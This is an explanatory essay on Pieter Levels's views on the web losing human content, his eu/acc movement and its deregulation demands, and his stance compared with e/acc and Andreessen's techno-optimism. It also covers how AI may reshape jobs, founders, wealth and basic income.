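On 8 August 2026 Levels wrote about work that people mostly do unpaid, sharing opinions and answering questions online. His post *The Dead Internet Theory could become real* takes its name from the idea that bots have replaced most human activity online. Levels used to search Reddit for opinions when choosing products such as action cameras, and now he asks his AI. If everyone does the same, he argued, nobody will post questions on sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, and Reddit will fill up with bots promoting brands. AI models learn from what people write on such sites, so they would lose their supply of fresh training data.

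Levels thought the web would probably die and AI companies would have to look elsewhere for data. He did not know what would replace it. He imagined companies filling warehouses with products to review them, and humanoid robots backpacking in South-East Asia to gain life experience. AI companies might also train on their users' chats.

His argument is stronger for cameras than for code. An AI system can write a program, run it and learn from the errors, but someone has to take a new camera out in the rain to find out whether it leaks. Chats could supply some of that knowledge, because people tell chatbots what they bought and what broke. AI companies would then privately hold information that people used to publish. It would also be harder to start a site like Nomad List, which began with strangers filling in a public spreadsheet.

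## How far does he share the views of accelerationists and techno-optimists?

Levels founded a European offshoot of accelerationism and shares the movement's dislike of regulation. But he is much less sure than its leading figures that people will stay in charge of AI, or that founders like him will benefit from it.

### Two American manifestos

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants the world to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, set out its ideas with another anonymous writer in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argue that the universe favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that civilisations do this through greater intelligence. They don't mind if that intelligence stops being biological. They trust competition and adaptation more than central control,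 so they oppose rules meant to slow AI down. They write about civilisation as a whole and say little about jobs.

Techno-optimism is the view that new technology is the main source of human progress and should rarely be restrained. Its best-known statement is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies. He lists Beff Jezos among the movement's "patron saints". Andreessen argues that human wants are endless, so there will always be work, and that technology raises wages by making workers more productive. He rejects a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, because it "would turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He considers delaying AI through regulation a form of murder, because he believes AI could prevent deaths.

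### The European version

Levels started eu/acc, or European accelerationism, with a post on X on 29 April 2024. He used the slogan "Innovate, don't regulate" and opposed a "degrowth anti-tech anti-capitalist mind virus" that he thought had infected most Europeans. Degrowth is the idea that rich countries should shrink their economies to protect the environment.

His grievance was first about culture and then about law. In *eu/acc AMA*, a question session he held on Product Hunt in February 2025, he recalled that even fellow business students had laughed when he said he wanted to be an entrepreneur. When his internet business was making thousands a month, people in Amsterdam still asked when he would get a "real job".

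Levels gathered proposals from his followers, and by August 2025 eu/acc's *Manifesto* contained 12 demands. Several would help small companies directly, such as no corporate tax for a new business's first three years and a single type of company valid across the EU. Others have little to do with start-ups, including more nuclear power, English as the EU's main language, and easier immigration for skilled workers but harder immigration for unskilled ones. The movement also wants Europe to embrace AI, teach it in schools and avoid "premature regulation". These are mostly ordinary political reforms, unlike e/acc's ideas about energy and non-biological minds. None of the 12 deals with people who lose their jobs to AI.

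Levels, who has no staff or lobbyists, claims some influence on European policy. In September 2024 he wrote on eu/acc's channel that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had called him for advice on a report about European competitiveness and had included his text in it. Indie Hackers also reported that Draghi consulted him, but the claim about the text is Levels's own. The manifesto lists the European Commission's later plans to trim its privacy and AI laws among the movement's achievements. This probably gives the movement too much credit, because many businesses had made the same complaints, and Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, had proposed a Europe-wide company form in a report published shortly before eu/acc existed.

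### Rules for a company of one

Levels's case against regulation comes from the way he works. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Google had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT but was too bureaucratic to release a product, whereas he could launch from a hotel room and did not "need to ask legal". He loses some of that advantage when every business must study a law and document its compliance. In the Product Hunt session he granted that the EU's laws were well intended, but said that a "one-man or small startup", unlike a billion-dollar corporation, can't hire lawyers and bookkeepers to comply.

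Compliance can take a much larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's, which supports his view. Suppose complying with a privacy law costs a founder €15,000 a year in advice and paperwork. That is 15% of revenue for a business that takes in €100,000. A company with revenue of €100 million could spend ten times as much on compliance, and it would be only 0.15% of its revenue. The founder also loses working days, with nobody else to do the work in the meantime.

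His remedy is to exempt businesses with less than €10 million in annual revenue from several laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's main privacy law, the AI Act, and certain labour laws. They would also be exempt from VATMOSS, a system for charging sales tax at the rate of each customer's country. His own product revenue is well below the limit, so he would qualify.

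Revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a business can do, and Levels's success as a solo founder shows why. By 2024 he had trained Photo AI on the faces of about 36,000 people, and at least one nude image had got past his filter. If AI lets one person serve as many customers as a company of 50, that person can also mishandle as many customers' data. A law could instead excuse small firms from paperwork but keep the duties that protect customers. That would address most of Levels's complaint, though not his demand for a full exemption.

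He has exaggerated the effect of the AI Act in particular. When Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner he blamed for it, resigned in September 2024, Levels wrote that the Act had "made it impossible to build an AI startup in Europe". *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains that the law came into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems into tiers according to risk. Its first bans did not apply until February 2025, so it could hardly have made AI startups impossible by the time he wrote. Levels, who lives in Portugal, was running two profitable AI image services at the time, which is also evidence against his claim. The Act may still have discouraged founders who feared the coming rules.

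American techno-optimists have shown interest in Levels too. Andreessen answered an eu/acc post with a heart-eyed emoji in December 2024, and Acharya (2026), of Andreessen's firm, named Levels among the people building apps live for an audience in *Software's YouTube Moment is Happening Now*. But Levels is wary of venture capital, which is Andreessen's business. He told Fridman that he suspected "dodgy finance stuff" between investors and the companies they buy and sell, though he admitted he had no concrete evidence. By then he had started investing in start-ups himself, on a smaller scale.

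### "Everyone is eating everyone"

His posts of July 2026 are hard to fit into either manifesto. On the 20th, Levels wrote that American AI companies would eventually replace all apps and websites, while Chinese companies were releasing open models to make sure the Americans had no "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. He concluded that "everyone is eating everyone." In September he again made much the same prediction about apps and websites.

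The discussion seems to have started with an earlier post in which Levels called AI the great equaliser. Weston Ostler, a reader, credited him with the idea in a reply and added that AI was a "massive moat destroyer". Such an equaliser lets a solo founder compete with larger companies, but it also lets everyone else compete with that founder. *The AI Bubble is Bursting*, an essay on the novelist Hugh Howey's website, argues that "when everyone can make an app, there's no profit in making apps."

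That evening Levels quoted another user's view that the only winners would be people who specialise in "asymmetric coups" and surf every wave while AI is artificially cheap. He called it "probably right". This fairly describes his own career since 2022, from the AI photographs to the flight simulator. Few people could live like that, and it depends on AI companies continuing to undercharge.

In other posts that month he went further, calling himself optimistic by nature but writing that people no longer control the direction of AI and that the "real winner" is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. He cited Elon Musk's comparison of humanity to a boot loader, the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. Arena's *The Silicon Man* traces the remark to 2014, when Musk hoped that people were not "just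 the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it increasingly probable. Musk repeated the idea in 2025 without expressing that hope.

Levels's version reads mostly as resignation. He seems neither to have welcomed the outcome, as e/acc's founders do, nor to have asked anyone to prevent it. He also disagrees with Andreessen about who is in control, since Andreessen insists in his manifesto that the machines work for us. On that point Levels is closer to e/acc's founders, who also doubt that anyone can stop the process, but he doesn't share their delight.

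He added that he is no AI researcher and was giving one person's view. He knows a great deal about selling software on his own but has no special knowledge of whether superintelligence is coming. The posts are also hard to reconcile with eu/acc. Someone who thinks the race can't be stopped may still want Europe to share in the gains before it ends, but Levels hasn't explained why a tax break for founders would matter much once superintelligence had prevailed.

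### Two cheerful answers

Two optimists in the same online discussion predicted better outcomes. Shital Shah, an AI researcher, expects entrepreneurship to replace jobs, meaning that if AI can do the work of a whole staff, people who would have looked for an employer can run their own companies. Victor Taelin, a programmer who founded a software company, expects prices to fall so far that nobody will need a basic income.

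Amjad Masad, who runs the vibe-coding company Replit, agrees with part of Shah's forecast. He told Platformer that there would be more companies and more jobs overall. But he was "100 percent sure" that companies would get smaller and lay people off, and he called it "cruel" to tell workers in their 50s to retrain. He thinks this is the government's problem and that the government isn't thinking about it. Masad sells the tools that new founders would use, so he has a reason to play down the harm to workers, which makes his admission more credible.

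Taelin's answer resembles Musk's claim that AI will make money disappear. *Elon Musk says AI will make money disappear* (Fore, 2026) reports a reply from Michael Saylor, a bitcoin billionaire. Saylor agrees that technology has turned the luxuries of kings into everyday goods, but says people are "status-oriented animals" who will keep competing for whatever remains scarce, such as a house on the best street, and will need some way to pay for it.

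Cheaper goods would not remove the need for an income. Suppose someone spends $3,000 a month, of which $1,200 is rent. If AI cuts the price of everything except housing by 95%, the other $1,800 falls to $90, and the total is $1,290. That would greatly help anyone with an income, but someone who has lost their only income still couldn't pay it. Under Taelin's forecast, a basic income could become much cheaper to provide, because $1,290 would buy what used to cost $3,000. It would be unnecessary only if housing and other essentials became almost free as well.

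### Who would gain?

L Rudolf L, a writer on AI, argues that AI able to replace most workers would make existing wealth more powerful. Money can already buy a factory, but talent is surprisingly hard to buy because gifted people are rare and difficult to recognise, and many care about something other than pay. An AI worker would have none of these drawbacks, and anyone with enough computer chips could copy the best one thousands of times. People who have only their labour to sell would then lose their bargaining power, first with employers and eventually with governments that no longer depend on their work.

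He accepts that today's AI makes it easier to start a company. But an investor with more capable AI could launch hundreds of AI-run start-ups without a human founder. On this account, one-person companies are a stage on the way to companies without founders, and ambitious people without money lose one of their last ways to rise. A basic income might keep everyone fed without restoring that chance.

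The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reach a similar conclusion about wealth in a passage quoted in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. They expect that once machines can fully replace workers, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at that point, or to their heirs, unless governments around the world tax capital heavily.

Both arguments assume that AI can do almost any paid work, and employment figures so far show nothing close to that. David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said on the *Possible* podcast in 2025 that he worries less about work running out than about a nearer danger, that automation will make valuable skills so common that they lose their value. People would still have jobs, but worse-paid ones. His argument applies to founders as well as employees, and it is close to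 what Levels wrote in June 2026 about software becoming a commodity.

"Start your own company" is a weak answer to any of this. A founder needs money to live on until customers arrive, and in the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2024, only 55% of American adults said they had savings to cover three months of expenses. Most of Levels's products failed, so three months would often not be enough. He also took more than a decade to build his audience. People differ in skill too, and Skycak, in *AI Tools Are Multipliers, Not Equalizers*, points out that AI helps beginners but helps experts more. If it multiplies everyone's ability by ten, a beginner goes from 1 to 10 and an expert from 10 to 100, so the gap grows from 9 to 90.

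There are also too few customers for most displaced workers to replace their jobs by starting businesses, though some could. Levels advises charging at least $30 a month, and at that price a founder needs about 167 subscribers to take in $5,000 a month. If ten million Americans tried to replace their wages this way, they would need nearly 1.7 billion subscriptions, or about 13 for each of the country's roughly 130 million households, at a cost of $385 a month per household. Sales to businesses and foreigners would reduce the number households had to buy, and not every founder would sell software. But those households would include the people who had lost their jobs, and all of them could ask an AI to make the product instead.

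Others look to governments. Jason Stockwood, a British minister, has warned that AI could make a small elite even richer "because they control the capital and the technologies", and has suggested taxing technology companies to pay for a basic income (Fortune, 2026). According to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is open to such payments. Sam Altman of OpenAI once championed them but now prefers that the public collectively own part of AI. An ownership stake would come closer to meeting L Rudolf L's objection, because it would give people some capital as well as an allowance.

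Levels seems not to have answered these critics or taken a clear position on basic income. In June he noticed that money was concentrating in a few AI companies, but eu/acc's demands include no plan to spread it. He came closest to a position on basic income when he told Fridman that people need hard work and "something to wake up to". That resembles Andreessen's objection to basic income, though Levels was talking about depression, not welfare. He also told Fridman that he had been coding and making music long before either earned him anything, which suggests that people with a guaranteed income might keep making things too.
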